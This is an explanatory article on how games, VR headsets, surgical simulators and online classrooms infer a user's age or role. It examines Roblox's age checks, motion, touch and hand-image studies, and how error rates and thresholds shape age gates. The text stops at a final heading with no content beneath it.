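# Inferring a user's age or role automatically in games, virtual reality, simulators and virtual classrooms

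## What does it mean to infer a user's age or role?

In automatic classification, software assigns a person an age, an age group, a role or a skill level without asking for proof. Games, virtual-reality headsets, training simulators and online classrooms record data such as how users move, what they play, when they speak and how hard they press on a simulated instrument. A classifier, which is a program trained on labeled examples to sort cases into categories, uses these records to guess which category a user belongs to. The operator can then use that guess to open or close features, or to change what the user sees.

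The gaming platform Roblox, for example, has required a facial age check of anyone who wants to chat since January 2026. Software estimates the user's age from their face, and Roblox places them in an age band. WIRED's *Roblox's AI-Powered Age Verification Is a Complete Mess* includes a complaint from a player who said they were 18 but had been placed in the 13 to 15 band, though WIRED had only players' word for their true ages. Under the rules that Roblox described to Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, users in that band can chat with people aged 9 to 17 and with contacts on a "trusted friends" list. An adult placed in that band by mistake can therefore chat with children as young as nine, but not with other adults unless they are trusted friends.

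*The Virtual Operative Assistant* (Mirchi, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that infers the role of a trainee at a brain-surgery simulator. The trainee removes a virtual tumour with two instruments, and the program computes four measures from the recording: the greatest force on one instrument, the rate of bleeding, the distance between the instrument tips and the acceleration of one instrument. It then labels the trainee "skilled" or "novice" on a screen, with a percentage for each. Force and bleeding count as safety measures, and a trainee who misses the target on either must repeat the operation before moving on to the lesson about instrument movement.

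### The vocabulary of age

Age assurance means establishing a person's age or age group by any method. In self-declaration, the user types a birthday or ticks a box and the service accepts the answer. Age verification calculates age from an authoritative record, usually an identity document. Age estimation means guessing age from the body, such as the face, a hand, the voice or movement. Age inference means guessing it from records and behavioural data that a service already holds, such as account history or a player's habits. Inference runs in the background, as *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) points out, so the user need not submit anything and may not know it is happening.

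Specialists disagree about where estimation ends and inference begins. Lueks and colleagues treat patterns of game play as a basis for inference. The international standard on the subject, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection — Age assurance systems* (2025), classes the analysis of behaviour as estimation and reserves "inference" for verified facts that imply an age, such as holding a credit card. For virtual environments, it is more useful to distinguish signals from the body, which a system can capture in one sitting, from a history of behaviour, which takes time to build up. Under that distinction, head and hand movements in a headset support estimation, and habits of play support inference.

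A service may combine these methods. Roblox estimates age from the face, lets adults correct a mistake with an identity document, and prompts a further check when someone's play does not fit the age on file. Lueks and colleagues have high confidence in verification, but low to medium confidence at best in estimation and inference. They found no clear data on how well inference works, and they doubt that a service can usually tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old by their behaviour.

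### Three meanings of "role"

"Role" has no such settled vocabulary, and people use the word for at least three different things. One is a credential, such as a surgeon's licence, a teacher's contract or a place on an enrolment list. An authoritative body issues the record, and software can check it. But software cannot infer a credential from behaviour, because a skilled unlicensed person may produce the same behavioural data as a licensed one.

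Role can also mean what someone is doing in a session. A classroom recording, for example, shows who is teaching and who is answering. The classifier in *Multimodal Speaker Identification in Classroom Environments* (2026) distinguished teacher speech from student speech with 99.3% accuracy. The method in *Label-Free Role-Aware Segmentation of Classroom Recordings* (2026) finds the teacher from the structure of the recording, without a stored sample of the teacher's voice, but it is less reliable when teacher and students sound alike. Neither method shows who is qualified to teach, since a qualified teacher may be sitting silently at the back of a colleague's lesson.

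Finally, role can mean skill level, which is what the surgical simulator reports. Studies tend to mix this meaning with the others. *Construct Validity of a Virtual Reality Simulator for Surgical Training*, a study of simulated knee surgery, presents "novice" and "expert" as each surgeon's "true role" and reports that the simulator's measurements predicted it with 100% accuracy. In the brain-surgery study, Mirchi and colleagues assigned labels by career stage, classing neurosurgeons, fellows and residents in their fourth year or later as "skilled" and medical students and more junior residents as "novices".

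The choice of label affects what an error means. The program classed four of the 22 novices as skilled. The classification may be wrong, or those four may have operated well for their stage, and a label that records only years of training cannot show which. A date of birth may be hard to obtain, but a researcher who has it can check whether an age estimate was right. Skill has no equivalent record, so a skill classifier can only be as sound as the measure its makers chose to stand in for skill.

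### From evidence to decision

The path from a person's behaviour to a closed feature has four steps. Ma, Dumaru and colleagues (2026), in *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem*, set them out in a September 2026 review of research on children and age checks:

1. Evidence: what the user supplies or the system observes.
2. Evaluation: the program, person or institution that assesses the evidence.
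3. Claim: what the evaluation establishes, such as "over 18" or "13 to 15".
4. Decision: what the service does with the claim.

In the Roblox case, the evidence is a face, the evaluation is an outside vendor's estimation model, the claim is an age band and the decision is a set of chat limits. The same steps apply to inferring a role, which Ma and colleagues did not study. In the simulator, the evidence is a recording of forces, positions and bleeding, and the evaluation is a weighted sum of the four measures. But the simulator produces more than one claim from this evidence, and the overall label does not decide whether a trainee must repeat the operation. A very good score on one measure can outweigh a poor score on another, so a trainee can be labelled "skilled" but still have to repeat the operation for missing the bleeding target.

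Separating the steps helps to locate a fault. A perfect estimator gives the age of whoever is in front of the camera, so if an older brother has borrowed the headset, the evaluation is sound but the evidence comes from the wrong person. Separating the steps also shows what information is lost between them. A passport and a ticked box can both produce the claim "over 18", and a service that receives only the claim cannot tell which it was based on, even though different methods produce different kinds of error. A document check either matches or does not, whereas an estimator can be wrong by a little or a lot, and its errors do the most damage near the age limit.

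Ma and colleagues reviewed 85 publications from 2020 to February 2026 and extracted 251 processes from them. Only 159 of the processes specified all four steps, and publications most often left out the decision. Rights and access came up as a concern in 52 publications, privacy in 46, and accuracy, error and fairness in 25. These counts measure how much attention a subject receives, not the quality of the work. According to Ma and colleagues, none of the 85 publications reports how often a system is wrong about a fifteen-year-old. Some such figures exist elsewhere. Lueks and colleagues cite 2024 tests by the US standards institute NIST in which every facial algorithm placed fewer than 35% of 13-year-olds within a year of their true age.

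### Closing a feature or adapting it

A gate is a rule that opens or closes a feature according to the assigned age or role. Customising uses the same assignment to change how a feature looks, reads or teaches, while leaving it open. The same inferred age can be used for both. In June 2026, Roblox introduced account types for different ages (Bonk, 2026, *Roblox rolls out its new age-gated account tiers globally*). The type for ages 5 to 8 has its own background colour, and all communication is off by default. If the software judges a nine-year-old to be eight, the wrong colour will hardly matter, but the closed chat will cut the child off from friends until a parent steps in.

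The simulator, too, uses its assessment of the trainee in two ways. It chooses spoken advice and demonstration videos based on which measures the trainee missed, and a capable trainee who receives unnecessary advice loses a few minutes. It also decides whether to send the trainee back to the start. A mistake there can make a capable trainee repeat a whole operation, or pass someone who has not learned to limit the bleeding.

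This difference changes how good the evidence has to be. ISO/IEC consider self-declared age alone ineffective for controlling access to something restricted, but note that it can help a service offer age-appropriate information. By the same reasoning, Ma and colleagues recommend that designers start with the decision, which determines what claim the service needs. The claim then narrows the acceptable evidence, and designers choose the evaluation method last. In practice, a company may well start with the method, because vendors sell methods.

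Customising can still harm users, who may never learn that a classifier gave them simpler text or easier exercises and so have no reason to ask for a correction. A user who finds the chat closed at least knows that something has gone wrong and can complain. Customising can also restrict access. If a training program leaves the advanced exercise off the menu of a user classified as a beginner, the exercise is closed to that user unless they already know it exists.

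### Counting the errors

Suppose 100 users ask to enter an adults-only room in a virtual world. The table gives invented results for four situations.

| Situation | Adults admitted | Adults refused | Children admitted | Children refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 adults and 10 children, original threshold | 84 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 90% |
| Same users, higher threshold | 72 | 18 | 1 | 9 | 81% |
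| Same users, no gate at all | 90 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 90% |
| 60 adults and 40 children, original threshold | 56 | 4 | 16 | 24 | 80% |

Accuracy is the share of all users whom the system places correctly. With the original threshold, the system admits 84 adults and refuses 6 children out of 100 users, so its accuracy is 90%. It wrongly admits 4 of the 10 children, a false admission rate of 40%, and wrongly refuses 6 of the 90 adults, a false refusal rate of about 6.7%. Accuracy combines both kinds of error, and because most users are adults, it mostly reflects how the system treats adults. Admitting everyone would also give 90% accuracy, even though all 10 children would get in. ISO/IEC therefore recommend that providers report both error rates, which they call the false positive rate and the false negative rate.

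The threshold is the score above which the system admits a user. A hand-image age check in *Dorsal Hand Images for Immersive (XR) and Privacy-preserving Age Assurance* (2026) shows where such a score comes from. For each hand the model produces an estimated age, μ, and a measure of its own uncertainty in years, σ. The probability that the person is an adult is then

p = 1 − Φ((18 − μ) / σ)

where Φ gives the proportion of a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, that lies below a given point. Take an estimate of 21 years. If the uncertainty is 3 years, the probability of adulthood comes to about 84%. If it is 7.5 years, close to the typical error of the best hand model in that study, the probability drops to about 66%. A threshold of 80% would admit the user in the one case and refuse the same user in the other, although the estimated age has not changed.

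Raising the threshold reduces false admissions but increases false refusals. In the invented example, it cuts the number of children admitted from four to one and triples the number of adults refused. Accuracy falls by nine points, but an operator mainly worried about children in the room would probably still prefer the stricter setting.

The base rate is the share of classified users who belong to a given group, here children. The last row of the table changes only the crowd and keeps the original software, threshold and error rates. With 40 children among the 100 users, accuracy drops to 80% and the number of children admitted rises from four to sixteen. The base rate also affects how likely a refused user is to be a child. Half of the refused users are adults in the crowd with 10 children, but only one in seven is an adult in the crowd with 40. An accuracy figure from a test group therefore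 does not carry over to a game whose players are much younger.

Estimators that output an age in years usually come with a mean absolute error, the average gap between estimated and true age. Four estimates that miss by 0, 1, 2 and 5 years have a mean absolute error of 2 years. The measure ignores whether estimates are too high or too low. An estimator that adds two years to everyone's age admits 16-year-olds to the adult room, yet it has the same mean absolute error as one that subtracts two years and refuses 19-year-olds. The measure also ignores how close a person is to the age limit. Judging a 40-year-old to be 30 is a ten-year error that doesn't affect admission, while judging a 17-year-old to be 18 is a one-year error that causes a false admission.

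The error also varies with age. For the face model in *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026), the mean absolute error was 0.75 years around age 5, 2.07 around 18 and 3.76 around 60. According to the same paper, error rates look better over a whole population than among people close to the age limit, who are the people an age gate is meant to sort.

Bare accuracy figures are nonetheless common. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, a 2025 scoping review, gives only accuracy for several simulator classifiers, including one that separates experts from novices with 90% accuracy. Mirchi and colleagues report 92% accuracy for the brain-surgery program, or 46 of 50 participants, but all four errors fell among the 22 novices, a false admission rate of 18%. All 28 skilled participants passed, so there were no false refusals. Because more than half of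 the participants were skilled, overall accuracy was higher than it would be in a class made up only of beginners, where the same error rates would give 82%. With just 22 novices in the study, a single different result would change that figure by almost five points.

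## Can movement, touch or hand images show whether a player is a child?

Face checks are awkward in virtual reality because the headset covers much of the face and its cameras point outwards. To take a selfie, the user must remove the headset and pick up a phone. According to *Dorsal Hand Images for Immersive (XR) and Privacy-preserving Age Assurance*, age checks also happen only at registration, so they cannot show who is wearing the headset later.

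A headset tracks movement and hands for the whole session, so software could estimate age from them in the background and repeat the estimate when the headset passes to someone else. Researchers have found signs of age in both, and in the way people touch and hold a phone. These signals separate young children from adults fairly well. They are much weaker around age 18, and most studies have tested few or no people of that age.

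### What a headset records

A typical virtual reality system tracks the headset and a controller in each hand, measuring the position and direction of each between 60 and 144 times a second. The application needs this motion data to draw the scene from the right viewpoint. In a multiplayer game, it also sends the data through a server to the other players' devices, which use it to move the user's avatar, the figure that represents the user. The device maker, the developer, the server's operator and the other players can therefore all obtain the data, and could use it to recognise individuals. To counter this, *Deep Motion Masking for Secure, Usable, and Scalable Real-Time Anonymization* (Nair, Guo and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to disguise the data.

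Body size is one sign of age. When a player stands upright, the position of the headset gives a rough body height, and the greatest distance between the controllers gives a rough arm span. *VR ProfiLens* (Jarin, Figueira and colleagues, 2026) recorded 20 people in 10 commercial VR apps and found that models inferring demographic attributes relied mainly on measurements like these. Size is a good clue to whether a player is six or thirty, but a poor one for telling sixteen from thirty, because many people are close to their adult height by their mid-teens.

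Movement also changes with age. Ziccardi, Hawe and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Motion Characterization Across Childhood via Augmented Reality Games*, recorded 133 children aged 6 to 17 at a state fair. The children sat in front of a screen and reached for two targets at once, one with each hand. A webcam tracked their wrists, so nobody wore a headset, but headset controllers record comparable hand positions. The average score rose from 26 targets in 50 seconds at ages 6 to 8 to 40 at ages 14 to 17.

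For 19 of the children, the researchers also reconstructed the movement in three dimensions. They measured how direct each reach was by dividing the straight-line distance from start to finish by the distance the hand travelled, so a perfectly straight reach scores 1. Older children took straighter paths and arrived sooner, even though their top speed was lower. They also anticipated the target better, while younger children tended to overshoot.

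Speed is a less dependable sign, because the gap between minors and adults varies with the task. In *Accessibility of Virtual Reality Locomotion Modalities to Adults and Minors*, Huang, Sankar and colleagues (2019) asked minors aged 7 to 17 and adults to travel towards groups of virtual fish and touch them. When players had to make real swimming strokes, minors took 287 seconds on average and adults 276, with a limit of 300 seconds. This method was so slow for everyone that it hardly separated the groups. The gap was wider with easier controls. Adults averaged 81 seconds with their quickest method, and minors averaged 118 with theirs. Only ten people from each group tried each method, and the researchers built no classifier, so the results are not evidence that speed can identify individual minors.

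### The Beat Saber study

Nair, Rack and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Private Personal Attributes of Virtual Reality Users*, tested age inference on a much larger group. They worked with players of Beat Saber, a rhythm game in which the player slices flying blocks with two virtual swords. Many players install an extension that uploads their scores to a public leaderboard, together with a recording of their movements that proves the score is genuine. The researchers put about 50 personal questions to 1,006 of these players and tried to infer the answers from the recordings. They proceeded as follows:

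1. They took the first 1,024 frames of each recording. A frame holds 21 numbers: three for the position and four for the orientation of each of the three tracked objects. At 60 to 144 frames a second, 1,024 frames last between 7 and 17 seconds.
2. They turned each attribute into a choice between two groups, such as "young" and "old".
3. They set aside some players from each group for validation and testing and trained on the others, drawing 10,000 recordings for each group. The groups were the same size in training and in testing, so random guessing would be right half the time.
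4. They trained a transformer, a kind of neural network that weighs every frame in a sequence against all the others, to turn the 21 × 1,024 numbers into a single score for one group or the other.
5. They classified 100 recordings from each test player and averaged the results to reach one verdict on that player.

The model placed 64.9% of single recordings in the right age group. After averaging, it placed 47 of 60 players (78.3%) correctly.

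If the errors in a player's recordings were independent of one another, a classifier that is right 64.9% of the time on a single recording would be right more than 99% of the time by majority vote over 100 recordings. The actual accuracy is far lower, so much of the error must come from the player and not from the particular recording. Some older players presumably move like younger ones in every game they play, so recording more of their games will not correct the mistake.

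The test sample is also small, at 60 players, so the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 66% to 87%. The 60 players appear to come from three rounds of 20, with a new random draw each time, so the same person may have been in more than one round. That would make the true interval wider.

The study is even less informative about children, because Nair and colleagues excluded people under 18 on ethical grounds. Their result is therefore about younger and older adults. They also made the task easier than an age gate's task would be. For attributes measured on a scale, such as age, they usually left out a wide band of people in the middle. The height model, for instance, used 191 of the 838 players who had stated their height. This suited their purpose of showing that motion data leaks personal information, but it removes the cases that matter most for judging an age gate.

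Other limits affect how widely the result applies. All the recordings come from one game, over 80% of the respondents were male, and the players stated their own ages. The players were also keen enough to compete on a leaderboard. Nair and colleagues were unsure whether the method would work as well on beginners, who may move less consistently and who include many children using a headset for the first time.

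The same study also inferred employment status, which is close to a role. From movement alone, the model identified it correctly in 43 out of 60 cases (71.7%). Nair and colleagues suspect that employment goes together with age, and that the model was detecting age. If so, a system designed to recognise students by their movements would probably mistake a 45-year-old student for an employee. It would make that mistake consistently, because the error comes from using age as a proxy, not from noise in the recording.

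### Headset and movement studies since 2023

Few researchers have studied age in particular. Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 publications on motion data and privacy in headsets in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"). Of these, 62 mainly present a method for extracting private information. Among those 62, 49 concern recognizing individuals and only 8 concern demographic characteristics such as age and gender.

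Jarin and colleagues tested a wider range of activities, with 20 participants playing everything from archery to flight simulators. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of the model's positive classifications that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Age inferred from head and hand movement scored between 63% and 70%, depending on the kind of app. The lowest score came from games in which players move like gorillas, pushing themselves along with their arms.

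Body size is harder to infer in games and flight simulators where players sit. Height inference scored 100% in rhythm games but 44% in the simulators. Age inference scored 70% in the simulators, as high as in any other kind of app, so the age models cannot have depended on height alone.

Sensors that track facial expression, which only some headsets have, predicted age with scores of 71% to 88%. Eye movement was the weakest signal, with scores of 49% to 60%. Jarin and colleagues correctly tested only on people whose recordings they had not used in training. But with 20 participants and five rounds, each round tested just four people, so one unusual participant could move a score by many points.

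Ziccardi and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate a child's age in years from 13 seconds of wrist movement. They also tested it on children who had not been in the training set. The root mean square error, which is similar to the mean absolute error but gives large mistakes more weight, was 2.77 years. Because the children's ages covered a narrow range, this is only slightly better than guessing "11" for everyone, which would have given an error of about 3 years, going by the number of children in each age group.

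The network sorted participants into age groups more convincingly than it estimated their ages in years. It seldom confused 6- to 8-year-olds with 14- to 17-year-olds, and it placed at least half of each of these two groups correctly. It often confused 9- and 10-year-olds with younger children, and it misplaced 11- to 13-year-olds into both younger and older groups. No adults took part, so the result cannot show whether movement separates teenagers from adults.

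Direct comparisons of children and adults are rare. Nair and colleagues cite a 2016 laboratory study by Jain and colleagues, which distinguished children's movements from adults' with 66% accuracy. That study did not use headset data.

### Touch and motion on phones

Touchscreens provide more evidence, because researchers have compared children and adults on them directly. Nguyen, Roy and Memon (2018), in *Kid on The Phone! Toward Automatic Detection of Children on Mobile Devices*, gave the same model of phone to 25 children aged 3 to 12 and 25 adults aged 24 to 66. Participants looked for differences between pictures, played a simple game and browsed videos while an app logged each touch and read the phone's motion sensors 100 times a second.

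The researchers expected children to have smaller fingertips, to make shorter and faster swipes, and to hold the phone less steadily. They measured how well these signals worked using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the program rates a randomly chosen child as more childlike than a randomly chosen adult. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Fingertip size alone gave about 0.6. A single swipe, described by 22 features such as its length, speed, pressure and curvature, gave about 0.83, and eight swipes together gave 0.99. With five seconds of sensor readings, the equal error rate was about 0.2%. This is the error rate when the threshold is set so that the program misclassifies the same share of children as of adults.

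Those figures are close to perfect, but the age groups in the study were easy to tell apart. No participant was between 13 and 23, so the program was never tested on telling teenagers from young adults. The children were also mostly small, since 19 of the 25 were 8 or younger.

The six children aged 9 to 12 were harder to detect than the younger ones. Using taps alone, the program still had an equal error rate of around 40% for them after 20 taps. Using swipes, it needed about 14 to match the accuracy it reached with 8 for the younger children.

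The testing procedure raises a further doubt. Nguyen and colleagues divided their data into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth and rotated, but they do not state that they kept each person's data together. If swipes from the same child were in both the training and the test parts, the program could score well by recognising that child, without learning anything that would help it classify new children. This is plausible because the phone signals they used can also identify individuals. They report that some earlier studies recognised people from motion sensors with over 99% accuracy.

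Earlier touch studies, which Nguyen and colleagues compare with their own, show a similar pattern. Vatavu and colleagues detected children aged 3 to 6 with 86.5% accuracy from one tap and over 99% from seven or more. Li and colleagues included children up to 11 and reached 84% accuracy for the youngest from one swipe and 97% from eight, but had too little data to classify older children by their taps. These results support the use Nguyen and colleagues had in mind, a parent's phone that switches to a child's mode when a small child picks it up, much more than they support an age gate at 16 or 18.

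Gharib, Cascone and Zizi (2026), in *A-GE*, describe a system from their company, Aerendir Mobile, designed for those higher limits. It uses a phone's motion sensors during ordinary handling to estimate whether the user is at least a given age, which the operator can set anywhere from 14 to 21. They developed it with about 250 people and tested it on about 350 others whose data had not been used to train the models. At a limit of 16, the best configuration was 93.8% accurate.

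This test is much sounder than the 2018 study in both size and procedure. But its 6% error rate is for the whole test group, and the rate among 14- to 17-year-olds may be well above that.

Gharib and colleagues suspect that the system works because small involuntary hand movements, which come from the nerves and muscles, change with age. To look for a link with the nervous system, they recorded phone motion and brain activity at the same time in six people. The correlation was about 0.19, so one signal accounted for less than 4% of the variation in the other. The system can work even if this explanation is wrong, but without a known mechanism it is harder to predict when it will fail, for instance with a user who has a tremor.

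The system also assumes that the readings come from the phone's real sensors. Someone could get past it by feeding in readings recorded from an adult's hand, and a child could ask an adult to hold the phone. The system keeps the raw readings on the device, and the researchers do not offer its result as a replacement for verified age. They tested the method on phones, so it is unclear whether it would work with headset controllers, which contain similar sensors but which players hold and swing quite differently.

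Nguyen and colleagues decided against using voice for their purpose because an app needs permission to use the microphone and a user may not speak during a session. Silence would also be a problem in a headset, because a voice classifier needs speech and children whose communication is off by default have no reason to speak.

### Photographs of the back of the hand

Headsets already track users' hands with cameras so that people can point and grasp without controllers. *Dorsal Hand Images for Immersive (XR) and Privacy-preserving Age Assurance* used those cameras to estimate age. Earlier studies had used photographs only of adults, often with the hand at rest under controlled light. Some had also trained and tested their models on the same people, which lets a model succeed by recognising the hand instead of estimating age.

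In this study, 436 people aged 10 to 67, including 200 under 18, put on a Meta Quest 3 headset and held their hands in front of it under eight lighting conditions. The researchers used the headset's depth sensor to remove the background from each image. They set aside 15% of the participants as a test group and trained four kinds of image network on the rest, so nobody's images appeared in both groups.

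The best hand network had a mean absolute error of 5.78 years. The face model for national ID systems, described earlier, was wrong by about two years around age 18, but it was tested on different people and under different conditions. The hand network's estimates from different photographs of the same person typically differed by almost three years.

To build an age gate from the estimates, the researchers used the formula in the previous section to calculate the probability that each person was an adult, then tried three thresholds. With this model's typical uncertainty, the thresholds amount to admitting only people whose hands look at least 23, 28 or 31 years old. The table gives the share of images that the gate misclassified in each age band.

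| Age | People in test group | Kind of error | Threshold 0.775 | Threshold 0.923 | Threshold 0.960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–12 | 8 | admitted | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 13–15 | 14 | admitted | 14% | 3% | 0% |
| 16–17 | 7 | admitted | 22% | 6% | 0% |
| 18–19 | 4 | refused | 50% | 86% | 95% |
| 20–24 | 9 | refused | 52% | 80% | 88% |
| 25–29 | 7 | refused | 22% | 72% | 84% |
| 30–39 | 5 | refused | 29% | 61% | 77% |
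| 40–49 | 6 | refused | 0% | 7% | 25% |
| 50 and over | 6 | refused | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| All adults | 37 | refused | 26% | 52% | 63% |

At the lowest threshold, the gate admits more than a fifth of the images of 16- and 17-year-olds and refuses half of those of 18- and 19-year-olds. At the middle threshold, which the researchers recommend, it refuses more than half of the adult images. At the highest threshold, it admits no minors but refuses 63% of adult images and nearly all of those from people just over 18.

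The zero is weaker evidence than it looks. The test group contained 29 minors, and only 7 of them were 16 or 17. Each contributed 16 images, but 16 images of one hand do not amount to 16 people. If the true rate of false admission is r, the chance of seeing none among n people is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a zero, at the usual 95% level, is the value of r that makes this chance 5%:

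r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 29 people, r is about 10%, and for the seven aged 16 or 17, it is about 35%. The result therefore rules out a gate that lets in half of all 17-year-olds, but not one that lets in a quarter of them.

The paper reports that the middle threshold admitted 0.9% of all minors, but its table implies about 2.9%, which is the average of the rates for the age bands (0%, 3% and 6%) weighted by the number of people in each. The 16- and 17-year-olds admitted, 6% of their band, would alone make up 1.4% of all minors. The 0.9% figure is therefore too low unless the researchers calculated it on some other basis, and 2.9% is the safer figure to use.

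Averaging the scores from several photographs of a person helps. At the middle threshold, using two images reduced the rate of false admission among 16- and 17-year-olds from 6% to 2.2%. Using four reduced it to zero, while the share of adults admitted stayed at about 48%. An operator could do this with almost no extra effort, since the headset's cameras capture the hands constantly. But this zero comes from the same seven teenagers as the earlier one.

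Averaging also removes only the error that changes from one photograph to the next. The model's root mean square error was about 7.5 years, and its estimates for the same person varied by about 2.9 years. If that variation were independent between photographs, averaging four of them would cut the total error only to about 7 years. The rest of the error is the same in every photograph of a person, so a 16-year-old whose hands look 30 in one will look 30 in the next. As in the Beat Saber study, more data on the same person soon stops improving the estimate.

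The researchers propose the hand check as a first filter, with a document check for anyone it does not admit. Under the strictest setting, most adults would need the document check. The researchers also suggest using looser settings to mute voice chat or limit social features during a session, where a mistake disrupts the user less than being refused entry.

### Why ages 15 to 19 are the hard case

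The physical signs of age fade in the mid-teens, before players reach the legal age limits. Ziccardi and colleagues conclude that 14- to 17-year-olds have fully abandoned the movement patterns of the youngest children. Scores in their game rose by between five and six points from each age group to the next up to ages 11 to 13, and then by fewer than three. A 15-year-old may still be improving, but the remaining change is small compared with the ordinary differences between people of the same age.

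Hand images give few clues to a person's age between the end of growth and the start of visible ageing, and most people turn 18 in or near that gap. Wrinkles, prominent veins and age spots take decades to appear. According to the dermatological research cited in the hand-image study, signs of ageing become consistent only from the late twenties, and earlier changes in the hand come mainly from growth.

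A person legally becomes an adult on a single day. Suppose a model's estimates scatter around each person's true age with a typical error of 7.5 years, and the system admits anyone who appears to be at least 28. It would admit about 7% of people who have just turned 17 and about 9% of people who have just turned 18. Lowering the threshold to 18 would admit about 45% of the first group and 50% of the second. Raising the threshold keeps out more 17-year-olds, but it also keeps out almost the same share of 18-year-olds, because a one-year difference is small compared with the error.

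Researchers have also collected the least evidence where the task is hardest:

| Study | Signal | Ages covered | Gap around the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Touch and phone motion | 3–12 and 24–66 | Nobody aged 13 to 23 |
| Nair and colleagues | Head and hand motion | 18 and over | Nobody under 18 |
| Ziccardi and colleagues | Wrist movement | 6–17 | Nobody over 17 |
| *Dorsal Hand Images for Immersive (XR) and Privacy-preserving Age Assurance* | Photographs of the hand | 10–67 | Seven people aged 16–17 and four aged 18–19 in the test group |

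These gaps have practical causes. Research with minors needs a parent's consent as well as the child's agreement, and some researchers, such as Nair and colleagues, avoid it. Children are also harder to record. Huang and colleagues discarded data from 17 of their 57 minors but only 3 of their 43 adults. Four of the minors felt unwell in the headset and stopped, and most of the other discarded records contained contradictory answers. Very few minors could complete more than one task without becoming tired or distracted, so a method that needs 100 recordings from each player would be hard to test on them.

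By the same formula as before, showing with 95% confidence that a gate admits fewer than 1% of 16- and 17-year-olds would require testing at least 299 of them, with none admitted.

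## How do games and chat services infer age from account behaviour?

Games and chat services infer age from records such as how old an account is, when its owner is online and which games and groups they join. These records take months or years to build up, whereas a headset can record a player's movements or hands within seconds. Large services already hold these records, so they can assign an age group to every account without asking the user for anything. Roblox, Discord (a chat service that many players use to talk during games) and ChatGPT (OpenAI's chatbot) all do this.

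### What account records reveal about age

The age of the account is the simplest signal. Discord claims that it can place most users in an age group with basic signals like this one. Few people open an account before they can read and type, so its age gives a rough minimum for the owner's age. Even someone who joined at eight is 19 after eleven years. A five-year-old account is less conclusive. An owner who joined at 13 is now 18, but one who lied and joined at 10 is 15. A new account shows almost nothing about age, because people of any age can open one.

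Long membership is therefore good evidence that someone is an adult, but a new account is a poor sign that its owner is a child. Even long membership is only reliable if the same person has kept the account, and some people sell their accounts or pass them on to younger siblings.

Other signals are weaker on their own. According to Discord's help pages, its model also considers which types of servers (group chat spaces) the user belongs to, general patterns of activity, and whether the account has a payment method on file, though the card may be a parent's. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the age of the account, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. Someone who is never online during school hours may be a pupil or a teacher.

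The services differ over whether software may analyse what people write. Discord promises not to look at messages, calls or other content, while one of Roblox's models detects wording that tends to go with a certain age. Roblox's *Beyond the Selfie* (2026) acknowledges that language also varies with culture and community, and that parents may enjoy the same games as their children.

### How Roblox combines the signals

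Roblox checks a user's face at one moment, and afterwards a child may take over the account. Its behavioural system therefore looks every day for signs that the person using an account no longer fits the age on file. It processes close to two billion account-level records a day, in these steps:

1. It gathers five kinds of signal: whom users connect with and how often; what they play, when and for how long; how old and how active the account is; how they write; and a general profile of their habits. The profile comes from the software that recommends games, which Roblox retrains to predict age.
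2. A separate model handles each kind. For counts and totals, Roblox uses gradient-boosted decision trees, a long series of small yes-or-no flowcharts in which each new one corrects errors left by those before it. Text goes to a transformer, and the general profile to a small neural network.
3. Each model outputs a probability for every age band, for instance 25% for one band, 60% for the next and 15% for the one above.
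4. A further set of decision trees takes all these probabilities and produces the final estimate.
5. Automatic checks compare the results with what Roblox expects. If the spread of ages across the platform has shifted sharply, the system withholds that day's results.

With separate models, the system can still estimate age when one signal is missing, for example because a user has never typed in chat. Engineers can also replace one model without rebuilding the others. However, no model processes two kinds of raw signal together. Playing late at night may mean something different for a user whose friends are all students than for one whose friends are all ten years old, but the final step receives only each model's estimate.

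Roblox also calibrates the final estimate. In a calibrated system, 90% of the accounts given a 90% probability of belonging to an age band do belong to it. An operator can then require more confidence for harsher decisions, such as 70% before asking for another age check and 95% before closing the chat. But a system can be calibrated across all its users and still be overconfident about 17-year-olds if it is underconfident about other users.

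### Where the training labels come from

To recognise a 14-year-old's account, a classifier must be trained on accounts whose owners are known to be 14. The easiest label to get is the birthday that users typed when they joined, but many children typed a false one. Suppose 1,000 accounts share a pattern of play, and 800 of them belong to children. A model trained on correct labels would give an account with this pattern an 80% chance of belonging to a child. If a quarter of the 800 children had typed an adult's birthday, only 600 accounts would be labelled as children's, and the model would give a 60% chance instead.

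Testing the model on other accounts with typed birthdays would not expose the mistake, because about 60% of those accounts would be labelled "child" too. More data would not help either. Children have a reason to claim to be older and adults have little reason to claim to be younger, so the false labels would still push the estimate in one direction. A typed birthday does less harm as an input to the model than as a label. ChatGPT's model takes the stated age into account, and if OpenAI knows users' true ages from another source, the model can learn how much weight to give it.

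Roblox trains its behavioural model on nearly 30 million age labels from users who passed what it calls a strong age check. It does not specify which checks count as strong. If they include facial age estimates, the behavioural model will learn the face model's errors.

People who complete a strong check also differ from those who do not, so a model could learn to detect who tends to get checked instead of who is young. Roblox corrects for this by giving some users more weight. If 20% of adults but 5% of children had completed a check, each adult in the training data would count five times and each child twenty times. Roblox also uses raking, which adjusts the weights until the sample matches the whole population on one characteristic, then on the next, and repeats the cycle until all of them match. Roblox takes its population targets partly from user surveys.

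Weighting can correct only for characteristics that Roblox has measured. A child who avoids age checks to pass as an adult may behave differently from a child of the same age, country and playing time who completes one. Giving the second child more weight adds no information about the first, who is the kind of child an age gate is most meant to catch.

Roblox also removes labels that look unreliable. One method, Confident Learning, looks for labels that a model contradicts with high confidence. In early experiments, this kind of cleaning consistently improved performance. However, a correctly labelled adult who plays like a twelve-year-old looks just like a labelling error. Removing such adults from the training data makes the model more likely to misjudge others like them, and removing them from the test data hides those mistakes.

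### What Roblox's figures measure

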